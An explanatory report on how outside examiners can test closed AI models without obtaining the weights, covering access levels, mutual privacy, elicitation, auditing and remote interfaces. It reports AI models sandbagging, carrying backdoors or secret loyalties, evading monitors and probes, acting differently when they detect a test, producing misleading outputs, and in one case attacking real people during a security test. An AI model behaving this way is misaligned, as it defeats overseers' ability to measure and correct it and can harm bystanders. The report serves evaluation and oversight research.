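# Secure evaluation setups that let outside examiners test AI models without taking the weights

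## What the examiner wants to know and what the host wants to protect

External evaluation is the testing of an AI model by people outside the organisation that built it. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic give outside groups early access to some of their models, and several governments run institutes that do this testing too. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Examiners check, for instance, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon and whether the developer's safeguards withstand attack.

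Developers of closed models often let outsiders use a model but almost never let them keep a copy. A secure evaluation setup is a combination of machines, software, premises and rules that lets outsiders test a model without keeping a copy. The host is the developer or state that holds the model and lets others test it. The examiner is the outside person, company, nonprofit or government institute that tests it.

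### Why a copy of the weights is a copy of the model

A large AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs enormous amounts of data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. *California SB 53* (2025, in AGORA's copy), a law on large AI developers, defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs.

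To answer a question, software takes the text, does a very long series of multiplications and additions with the weights, and turns the result back into text. Someone who has the weights therefore needs little else to run the model. In its study of weight theft, the US research organisation RAND (2024) listed computing power and the model's architecture, meaning how the weights fit together, as the other requirements. A thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

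Running a model also costs far less than training one. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that rate, GPT-4's training cost would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

Besides losing money, the host worries about losing control of the model. While the model runs on its own servers, the host can watch for misuse, filter requests and cut off a user. It can do none of this with a copy that someone else holds. That person can also fine-tune the copy (train it further on chosen examples) so that it stops refusing harmful requests, and nobody can recall it. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, weights included, soon appeared on the file-sharing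 network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues class this as accidental exposure. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, told VentureBeat for *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that he probably spent almost half his time on "protecting that one file", meaning the model's weights.

California's law treats access to a model differently from transfer of its weights. Large developers must publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer. But giving a third party access to a model mainly to evaluate it does not count as "deploying" it, so it does not trigger the publication duties that come with deployment.

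The difficulty is limited to closed models, and it is worst when the host and examiner have reason to distrust each other. Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, and test it privately on their own machines.

Suppose state H hosts a closed model with one trillion weights and stores each weight in one byte. The file is then one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. State E worries about what the model can do and sends an examiner. H agrees to the visit because its own assurances would not satisfy E.

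The numbers are realistic, even modest for late 2026. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct* (2025), the programmer Willison gives the download size of Kimi K2, which also has a trillion weights, as 958.52 gigabytes. His *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) lists Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion weights and 1.56 terabytes, little more than half a byte per weight, because developers can store weights at lower precision to save space. One byte per weight is still a fair round figure. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) lists another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, at 753 billion weights and about 756 gigabytes.

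Most of the literature deals with examiners that are easier to host than a foreign state. Hurel and colleagues, whose work Google supported, consider only evaluation companies and independent researchers, not government regulators.

### How much the examiner gets to see

An examiner with black-box access sends the model inputs and reads its outputs. Grey-box access also lets the examiner see or adjust some of the model's internals. White-box access gives the examiner full access to the weights, the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to an answer) and the gradients (which show how a result would shift if each number changed slightly), as well as the ability to fine-tune the model. Examiners find more with deeper access because they no longer depend on happening to ask the question that brings out a behaviour.

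Black-box access can include more than the name suggests. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts the use of a helpful-only model, which is a version without the training to refuse harmful requests, as black-box access. It also counts reading the model's written reasoning and switching off the classifiers, the separate programs that screen inputs and outputs. In all these cases the examiner still only sends and reads text. The paper classes fine-tuning on the examiner's own data as grey-box access, or as white-box access if the examiner may also choose the loss function, the measure of error that the training reduces.

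Even an examiner with white-box access doesn't need to possess the weights. The host can run the examiner's operations on its own servers and return the results through an application programming interface (API), which lets programs send requests to each other. Researchers use the term "structured access" for interfaces like this, which permit some operations but withhold the weights.

Charnock and colleagues define three access levels by combining three things an examiner needs: depth of access, information about the model, and time. Each level includes everything in the one before.

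| Level | Access to the model | Information from the host | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with helpful-only versions, versions saved during training, written reasoning, and classifiers on or off | Topics in the training data, the standing instructions given to the model, statements about internal test results, design and performance of the safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Grey-box: fine-tuning on the examiner's data, control over how the model picks its next token, the probabilities it assigned to tokens, classifier responses | Settings for tools and for running the model, detailed description of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
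| AL3 | White-box: full activations and gradients, fine-tuning with a chosen loss function, full access to the classifiers | Breakdown of the datasets, full internal test reports and transcripts, thresholds of the safety filters | More than 20 business days |

The 20 days come from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access but leaves the word largely undefined. Charnock and colleagues offer their access levels as one interpretation, with AL1 matching the code's "best practice", AL2 "the state of the art", and AL3 methods beyond that, but acknowledge that others could read the code differently. In practice, examiners have had less time than even the lowest level calls for. Outside examiners of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week each.

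Having more access, information or time only partly makes up for having too little of the others. An examiner who has only a week cannot read a long file on the training data. Even a complete file will not make up for black-box access if the examiner is looking for a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a specific trigger appears in the input.

An agreement that uses the term "AL3" should spell out what it includes. Charnock and colleagues list activations, gradients and logits (the raw scores behind the token probabilities) and do not mention reading the weights. Hurel and colleagues adopted the same three levels but included full access to the weights in the top one. H could perhaps accept the narrower version, but granting the wider one without further protection comes close to handing over the terabyte.

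There is also very little experience with the top level of access. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no external evaluators had piloted white-box access on a closed model. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write that many evaluators do receive direct access to weights for certain high-stakes tests, but that these tend to be people with deep ties to the developer, such as its own employees. An examiner from a foreign state is very unlikely to have such ties.

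### The mutual privacy problem

The access levels measure what the host gives. They leave out what the host learns about the test, and the examiner has secrets too.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, set the problem out in terms of sets. Applied to H and E, it goes as follows. H has some body of information, and Private(H) is the part of it that H wants to keep from E. Required(E) is the part of H's information that E may need for the test. Private(E) and Required(H) are the same things with the roles exchanged. "Information" is meant broadly here: it includes know-how, objects such as models and datasets, and assurances that something is the case. If

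Private(H) ∩ Required(E) ≠ ∅,

then E needs something that H wants to hide, and there is a privacy problem. The problem is mutual if, in addition,

Private(E) ∩ Required(H) ≠ ∅.

Suppose E's biologists have written 300 unpublished questions about laboratory work with dangerous viruses. E wants to ask a helpful-only version of H's model these questions and, if possible, look at the activations while the model answers. H wants to keep the weights, architecture and training methods secret, and would rather not give anyone access to a version without safeguards, which is the kind E wants to test.

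The conflict is less direct on the other side. H needs assurance that the examiner is keeping to the agreed tests and is not, for example, trying to reconstruct the model from its outputs. H doesn't really need to know the questions, but the obvious way to get that assurance is to watch what the examiner does, which reveals the questions. The conflict therefore depends on how H supervises the test, so a technical solution may be possible.

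E has two reasons to guard its 300 questions. They reveal which steps in dangerous work E's experts consider difficult, which is sensitive information, and they lose their value as a test once H has seen them. In most benchmarks, a leak raises the score because the questions and answers end up in later training data, without any bad faith. Trask and colleagues cite Xu and others (2024), who found strong evidence of such leakage in roughly half of 31 models. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a dishonest host would want a lower score, and could train the model to fail those 300 questions while leaving the underlying knowledge in place.

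Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in the cars detected the official test and adjusted the engine controls during it. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

The simplest arrangements each protect only one party. If E sends its questions through H's ordinary API, H's servers receive them in readable form. If H hands over the weights, E can keep its questions private, but H loses control of the model. A promise by H to keep no logs would help only as far as E trusts it, since E has no obvious way to check. When the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, evaluated OpenAI's o3, they used a "semi-private" set of problems and held back the fully private one rather than rely on such promises.

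Not everyone agrees that the examiner should hide its methods from the host. After the evaluation group ARC (now METR) examined one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped it find more concerning behaviour had they known more about its methods. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but answer that a host can help by giving the examiner more access and information instead. That answer seems right for H and E, because advice on how to run the test would come from the party with the most to gain from a clean result.

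The host currently has more bargaining power than the examiner. Most external evaluation is voluntary, so a host that dislikes the examiner's terms can decline.

### The four claims and the three setups

What E can get out of the visit depends on what it is trying to establish. Let X stand for some dangerous task, such as guiding a trained biologist through the production of a dangerous virus. E may want to check four different claims:

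- Capability: the model cannot do X.
- Safeguard: the released system refuses X.
- Hidden behaviour: the model has no concealed behaviour.
- Identity: the model that E tested is the model in use.

The capability claim is about the most the model can do, so to test it, the examiner has to draw out the model's strongest performance through prompting, tools, fine-tuning or work on its internals. This is called elicitation. It is much easier with a helpful-only version of the model, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task.

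The safeguard claim concerns the system, meaning the model together with its filters, standing instructions and user interface. It can be true even if the model itself is able to do X. In that case the safeguards give no protection if the weights leak, because a thief would run the model without the filters.

The hidden-behaviour claim has no particular X. It covers backdoors and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in a test). Hurel and colleagues list types of evaluation that correspond fairly well to these three claims: tests of dangerous capability, safeguards, and a model's propensity for covert or deceptive behaviour.

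Their list leaves out the model's identity, though the other results mean little without it. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer may have a commercial motive to submit one version for testing and sell another. They suggest giving every version an arbitrary ID that discloses nothing else about it. In the running example, an ID would not be enough, because E would still have to take H's word for which model carried it. E will also want a helpful-only version for the capability claim and the released system for the safeguard claim. These have different weights, so E must also find out how they are related.

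H and E can choose among three setups. In remote testing, the model stays on H's servers and the examiner works from elsewhere through an interface. In on-site testing, the examiner travels to a secure site in H and uses machines with no outside connection. In the third setup, H loads the weights and E loads the questions into a secure enclave, and only the agreed results come out. An enclave is a hardware-protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter.

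## How depth of access limits what a test can show

Suppose E's examiner puts the 300 virology questions to H's model and gets no useful answer to any of them. H would like to report that the model cannot help with dangerous work. The model may lack the knowledge, but it may also have withheld answers it could have given, the examiner may have prompted it badly, or H's training may have suppressed the knowledge without removing it. Which of these explanations E can rule out depends largely on the depth of the examiner's access.

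### What 300 failures show

Elicitation has no natural end point, because there is always another prompt to try. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, and a prompt is not reasonable if it supplies the ability itself. In a test of translating French words, for example, it is reasonable to tell the model to imitate a professional translator, but not to paste in a French-English dictionary.

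A test observes only what a model does, not everything it can do. The claim that a model cannot do X is hard to disprove because the prompt that works may be one that nobody has tried. For the same reason, a failed attempt does not show that the model lacks the capability.

Repeating the attempt does add something. Suppose the model succeeds with probability p each time and the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no success in 300 attempts is (1 − p)^300. To find the highest success rate that is still compatible with 300 failures at 95% confidence, E sets this chance to 5%:

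(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The success rate is therefore below about 1%. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper limit at roughly 3/n after n failures and no successes. E would need about 3,000 attempts to lower the limit to 0.1%.

A rate below 1% can still be dangerous. If the true rate were 0.5%, E would have a 22% chance of seeing nothing in 300 attempts, while a user who made 1,000 attempts would have a 99% chance of at least one success. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which is often untrue of real question sets. If E's biologists wrote 30 questions in ten versions each, the failures would tend to fall on versions of the same question. The effective number of attempts might then be closer to 30, which would raise the limit to almost 10%. An average rate of 1% might also mean that the model reliably answers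 one question in a hundred.

The main limitation is that p is the success rate only for these prompts, these tools and this version of the model. Better prompts would have a different success rate, and E has no data on it. More attempts cannot fix this, because even thirty thousand attempts with poor prompts would only measure precisely how well those prompts work.

### The argument against relying on black-box tests

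The standard source for the wider argument is Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Their paper surveys many techniques, but the core of it comes down to a few steps:

1. An examiner with black-box access sees only the outputs for the inputs it tries.
2. The possible inputs vastly outnumber the ones anyone can try, so the examiner must choose among them by judgement.
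3. A model's behaviour on the inputs tried does not settle its behaviour on the others. Backdoors and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) are known examples.
4. "The model cannot do X" and "the model has no concealed behaviour" are claims about all inputs.
5. So no finite number of black-box tests can establish either claim without further assumptions.

The first step is a definition and the second is arithmetic. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that there are vastly more possible 20-token strings than particles in the known universe. The dispute is about the third step and the "further assumptions" in the last.

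Most product testing assumes that test inputs resemble those in ordinary use. This is often reasonable, but it fails when a determined user searches for exceptions, when, as Casper and colleagues warn, a host that knows the test has fitted the model's outputs to it, or when the model itself can distinguish a test from ordinary use. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) analyses this last case formally. The model's behaviour can depend on any regular difference between test inputs and ordinary ones, even a habit in how the examiner phrases prompts, without the model being certain that it is in a test. Some models might behave differently by accident, because their good behaviour does not carry over to unfamiliar inputs, and others strategically, but the examiner cannot tell which from the outputs alone.

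An examiner needs deeper access only when tests find nothing, because a single success refutes the claim that "the model cannot do X", however shallow the access.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the benefit of access to internals with a model that may be pandering to its users' political views. An examiner who sees only outputs can only collect conversations in which the model doesn't appear to pander. With activations, the examiner can train a classifier to detect whether the user seems liberal or conservative. If no classifier can do it, the model probably doesn't represent the difference and so can't base pandering on it, which is evidence even about conversations the examiner never tried. In the paper's table of techniques, copying the model's parameters is the only white-box operation that an examiner loses by working through the host's machines.

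Deeper access lets the examiner replace some assumptions about untested inputs with measurements, but the paper does not show that white-box access provides guarantees. It describes the methods for reading internals as imperfect and the thorough analysis of large networks as an open challenge.

### How far better black-box testing closes the gap

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum necessary for an audit, on the grounds that the results reflect how the system behaves in practice, the examiner can easily repeat the queries, and the host takes less risk than with deeper access. The first reason is a strong one when testing safeguards, since attackers also deal with the system from outside. It is weaker if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

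Several kinds of black-box access also give the examiner far more than the public gets. Testing a helpful-only model rules out refusal as the reason for a failure. Access to the model's written reasoning may reveal an intention that the final answer leaves out. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026), written for METR, observes that current models are still relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in reasoning and logs. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) needed access to the reasoning to find that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was significantly more likely than Claude Opus 4.6 to produce outputs that were misleading relative to its own reasoning.

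Visible reasoning is not fully reliable, though. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites experiments by Li and others in which frontier models sandbagged undetected in 16–36% of cases, even though a monitor was reading their reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026) that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

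Software can hold far more test conversations than a human team, but it can still miss a narrow behaviour. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models with a planted loyalty to a particular party, called the principal, which shows only under certain conditions. Petri, an automated auditing tool, could not reliably tell these models from normal ones. People who read the transcripts confirmed that the loyal behaviour had never come up in Petri's conversations. Detection rose only modestly when the auditors knew who the principal was. E would be in a worse position than those auditors because it does not know that there is a principal.

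Methods that use a model's internals also make mistakes. One common method is the linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations to estimate, for example, whether the model is being deceptive. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) reports that probes built by Goldowsky-Dill and others separated deceptive from honest answers with a score of 0.96 to 0.999. The score is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen deceptive answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so these probes were nearly perfect on their test sets. The same paper lists several later studies in which models evaded such monitors. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) adds that results vary between models and that probes struggle to generalise from one type of deception to another.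 This poor generalisation is a serious weakness for E, who is worried about a kind of deception that nobody has catalogued.

Methods that require deeper access are not always more effective. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a test model that outputs a marker when its situation looks like an evaluation. Telling the model in the prompt that it was not being evaluated reduced the marker's frequency to nearly zero on every dataset. Adjusting the model's activations with vectors, which requires access to its internals, worked less well.

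### What fine-tuning recovers

Nobody knows the full ability of an ordinary model, so researchers build models with a hidden ability of known size and test which methods recover it. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to do a task well only if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to perform like a much weaker model. They then fine-tuned the models on prompts without the password. For tasks that require long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Recovering it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, required a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem also recovered hidden performance on others.

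The method depends on good demonstrations. When the examples were often wrong, or the model could not imitate them well, performance stayed lower however many examples the team used. If people can recognise a good answer but cannot write one, reinforcement learning (training that rewards the better answers) can recover much of the ability, provided the model's first attempts are good enough. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people demonstrating the task. E would face that problem if H's model knew more virology than E's biologists.

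Che and colleagues compared attacks that need different depths of access. They made versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, using eight "unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove particular knowledge. Here the target was biology that could help someone cause harm. With one version from an earlier project, they had 65 models. They attacked each with five methods that change only the input and six "tampering" methods that change the activations or the weights. The table gives scores for the original model and four of the unlearning methods on a multiple-choice biology test, where guessing would earn about 25%.

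| Model version | Before any attack | After the best input attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An examiner who could only choose the model's inputs would have gotten a score of at most 28% from the model with representation rerouting, and might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. An examiner who could tamper with the same model would have reached 66%, almost the original score. The last method in the table was more resistant, but its models often struggled to write fluent text. The fine-tuning took no more than 16 training steps and 128 examples.

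The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. As a stricter check, the team used a private UK AISI attack that the people building the defences had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning is therefore useful even for testing a model that outsiders will only ever prompt, because it gives a cautious estimate of what a prompt not yet invented might extract. The five exceptions mean that this estimate isn't a strict upper limit.

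All 65 models descend from one small model, so the result may not hold for a model with a trillion weights. H could also object that E's fine-tuning taught the model the answers. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that in ordinary fine-tuning it is not always clear whether the training brings out a hidden ability or restores a lost one, and Che and colleagues did use biology papers in their attacks. But 128 examples seem unlikely to have taught a small model most of a biology exam. H's objection would be stronger with a larger training set, so the two sides should agree on the set's size and content beforehand.

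Researchers have since begun to standardise such tests. *TamperBench* (2026) collects tampering attacks and defences in one toolkit. It measures a model's general ability as well as its harmful behaviour, so that a defence cannot look strong just because it has made the model worse at everything.

### Looking for concealed behaviour

Finding out whether a model conceals something is harder than raising its score. In 2025, Marks and others planted an objective in a model and had four teams look for it without telling them what it was. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (2026). That is encouraging, but it is four attempts on a single model, and nobody can repeat the exercise with the same people once they know the answer. *AuditBench* therefore provides varied models with planted behaviours so that researchers can compare black-box and white-box tools repeatedly.

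The experiment closest to E's situation is in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team of three or four people at UK AISI and its partners prepared five versions of a 70-billion-weight Llama model. Two were sandbaggers, trained to underperform on certain tests, and three were benign but had odd behaviours that might look suspicious. A blue team of similar size had to identify the sandbaggers. The red team played the part of a dishonest developer, which E fears H might be.

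In the first phase, the blue team could read transcripts, try prompts and apply probes to the activations, but could not train the models. It had 160 person-hours, about as much as outside examiners of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three benign models of sandbagging. The probes correctly flagged a sandbagger, but the benign models' odd habits also triggered them, and the team did not know which signals to trust.

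In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 worked examples from the tests. It found the sandbagger it had missed but still got only two of five right, slightly worse than guessing. Black-box methods had mostly worked in an easier trial game, in which the red team had made little effort. Taylor and colleagues caution that ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate a detection rate.

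Elicitation worked much better in the same experiment. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration from the test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. Some benign models also improved, so an improvement did not show that a model had been sandbagging.

E can accept that for the capability claim, because it needs to know how well the model can do and does not have to prove that anyone cheated. But E still needs a demonstration to train the model on. Training on tests where the models were not sandbagging did not restore their performance on tests where they were, so E probably could not use harmless chemistry questions as a substitute. It would have to put a worked answer to one of its virology questions on H's machines, but that is the material E wants to keep from H. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that training on some problems carried over to others, but their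 models were not built by a team trying to defeat the examiners.

In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026), Agarwal and Agarwal report that examining model internals gave a weak signal on a model fine-tuned to sandbag. They could not tell whether the signal came from the sandbagging or from the fine-tuning itself, because they had no honest model with matching training for comparison. E would have the same problem. Only H could supply the comparison model, which E would then also have to trust.

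*Propensities Please* (2026) instead tests whether a model is willing to sandbag at all. The method uses fine-tuning to expose models that behave well only when they expect oversight. In its sandbagging test, the model gets harmless data-analysis questions and a warning that high scorers will lose some of their abilities. A model that then does badly might sandbag elsewhere. That result would not show E whether the model had sandbagged on the 300 questions, but it would be a good reason to distrust a low score.

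### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) credits the term to Needham and others, who showed in 2025 that leading models could distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use. This awareness is a problem only if it changes the model's behaviour, because the examiner then learns less about how the model behaves outside tests.

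Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, argues in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that this problem now calls for deeper access. Its argument relies partly on an experiment it ran with OpenAI, in which researchers edited the written reasoning of the model o3. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated about being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An examiner with ordinary black-box access can at best read a model's reasoning, and cannot edit it midway.

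Examiners who only read a model's reasoning also miss a good deal. In tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic analyzed the model's internals and found unstated awareness of being evaluated at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness stated in the written text.

Apollo Research therefore asks that outside examiners get at least raw reasoning, versions with reduced safeguards, fine-tuning and activations. If a developer can turn down a model's awareness of being tested, examiners should be able to as well. Raw reasoning and versions with reduced safeguards count as black-box access in the scheme of Charnock and colleagues, so the case for deeper access depends on the other items. Apollo Research has an interest here, as it would be among the examiners to receive this access, but its evidence is still strong because the key experiments come from the developers themselves or from joint work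 with them. However, the o3 result also shows that a flawed test can be worth running, because the model took covert actions in 13.2% of cases even with its speculation about tests left in.

By late 2026, evaluation awareness had become common in some tests. UK AISI found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one test, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model that considers this possibility may not believe it or act on it. Anthropic's own figures are closer to a measure of the effect on behaviour. Its reviewers, using tools that read the model's internals, linked awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) by the LessWrong contributor cheema. For three earlier models, the figures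 were between 32% and 36%. cheema reasonably complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

*Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 showed so much awareness of being tested that Apollo Research, which was examining them, did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment (whether its aims match its developer's) without substantial further experiments.

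A model's awareness that it is being tested weakens good results far more than bad ones. During a UK AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found in replications that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend that examiners treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to think that nothing is real. If H's model misbehaves in front of E, H cannot dismiss the result by saying that the model knew it was a test.

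Examiners can also make their tests more like ordinary use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that if a test has the same mix of tasks as real use, anything in the tasks that makes the model suspect it is being tested will also do so in real use, so the result still carries over. Matching the mix requires records of real use, which H has and E does not. With access to activations, E could instead check whether the model detects the difference between tests and real use. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) proposes training probes to predict from a model's activations whether it is in a test. If the probes keep doing better than chance, the model has information it could use to behave differently in tests, even if it has behaved well so far.

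### The least access that gives real evidence for each claim

An examiner needs black-box access and one success to show that a model can do a task. Supporting the claim that it cannot requires at least a helpful-only version of the model and the ability to fine-tune it on correct examples from the test itself, which corresponds to AL2 in the scheme of Charnock and colleagues. A low score after such training would be far better evidence of inability than 300 failed prompts. It would still be an estimate, and a less reliable one if the model may know more than the people who wrote the examples.

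Black-box access can provide useful evidence on the safeguard claim, as long as E tests the released system with all its filters on. Outside attackers face the same system, so a successful attack by E reveals a real weakness. Repeated failures by E are weaker evidence, because the 1% limit applies to E's own attacks and a real attacker would look for a better one. Fine-tuning the model also gives a rough idea of what better prompts might achieve. If H lets customers fine-tune the model, E must test that route too.

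The hidden-behaviour claim needs the deepest access, at AL3 or beyond. E should have activations and fine-tuning, plus honest comparison models and information about how H trained the model. Even this access provides only partial evidence. The blue team in the sandbagging games had probes, then training, and a weaker reference model that it knew to be benign, but it still misjudged most of the models.

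None of the three depths of access is enough to confirm that the model E tested is the one H released. E could read all trillion weights on the test machine and still not know which weights H's servers load for customers. Comparing the two systems' answers might expose a crude swap, but two different models can give the same answers to every question E asks. E needs evidence from the machines running the released model that links their weights to the ones it tested.

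## Remote testing through an interface

How much E's examiner can learn through remote testing depends largely on which requests H's software accepts.

### From a public API to structured access

If H sells access to its model, the examiner can open an ordinary account and use the public API without asking anyone. Charnock and colleagues explain that this is a poor test because the released system's filters can hide what the model can do, limits on the number of requests may prevent a statistically significant result, and testing starts only once the public can already use the model.

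Under structured access, H instead sets up a separate, restricted interface for a named examiner. Charnock and colleagues credit this proposal to Shevlane (2022) and Bucknall and Trager (2023), among others. The examiner might sign in to a temporary account that stops working when the agreed period ends. H's software checks each request against a list of permitted operations, runs it on the servers that hold the weights, and sends back the result.

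### What an interface can offer

The simplest interface accepts text and returns text. Its main advantage over the public API is that outside examiners can find a dangerous ability before the model is released.

A model's raw reasoning helps an examiner tell whether the model gave a bad answer because it lost track of the problem or because it left out a step it knew.

If H also lets E switch the filters off, E can measure how many dangerous answers they stop. For example, if the model gives 40 dangerous answers to the 300 questions with the filters off and two with them on, the filters stopped 38. Even with the filters off, the model may have refused many of the other questions, so E also needs a helpful-only version to find out how many of those the model could have answered.

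Token probabilities give E information about answers that the model did not produce. A model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and then picking one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before:

P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a correct answer has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.05, the model will give that answer 0.5% of the time. An examiner who sees only text could miss the answer in 300 attempts, but one who also sees the token probabilities can calculate how often it will appear. This calculation works best for short answers with a fixed wording. A laboratory protocol has many correct wordings, and if the model reasons before it answers, the probabilities depend on the reasoning it happened to write. H also takes a new risk by sharing token probabilities, because they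 can reveal details of the model's architecture.

The examiner can also fine-tune the model through the interface by uploading a file of questions with correct answers. H's servers train a copy of the model on the file, and the examiner then questions the copy. Fine-tuning recovered hidden abilities when prompts could not. H would have to turn off any screening of training files, since the examiner's file would be full of dangerous biology.

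The interfaces that give the most access run the examiner's own code on the model's internals. Suppose H's model has 60 layers and computes 7,000 activations per token in each. For 300 question-and-answer pairs of 1,000 tokens each, that comes to 126 billion numbers, or about 252 gigabytes at two bytes each. E can avoid downloading them by sending a program that reads the activations in one layer, trains a linear probe on them and returns only the probe's accuracy, or at most its 7,000 or so coefficients. H would want to read the program before running it, because code that can reach the activations might also reach the weights.

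*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds another item, the rules a system uses to route requests. Some products send different requests to different models, so E needs to know whether its virology questions go to the same model as everyone else's.

H also learns more about E from each deeper operation. Text requests reveal E's questions, fine-tuning reveals the correct answers, and analysis code reveals which signs of deception E knows how to look for.

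### What companies have given examiners

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside groups' access to GPT-5 before its release. Their tests covered long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. One was SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which is close in subject to E's 300 questions. OpenAI provided early versions of the model and selected results from its own tests. Groups working on biology and cybersecurity could use versions with and without safeguards, and several others could read the model's raw reasoning. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI also told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

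OpenAI's account includes no case of outsiders fine-tuning a closed model. For gpt-oss, its open-weight models, OpenAI did the worst-case fine-tuning itself and asked outside experts to review the methods and results. It argued that few groups outside the major labs have the infrastructure for such experiments. The reviewers got OpenAI to change its procedure. But E's purpose is to test H's assurances, so E would be in a weak position if it could only review an experiment that H had designed and run.

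Government institutes have had deeper access to the safeguards. Between May and August 2025, OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its safety monitoring models, according to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*. Anthropic gave UK AISI and its American counterpart access to Claude at several stages of development, along with the classifiers it uses to catch jailbreaks. The testers found a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many kinds of harmful request, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching them. Both companies were dealing with their own government or a close ally, so the access they gave is weak evidence of how H would treat E.

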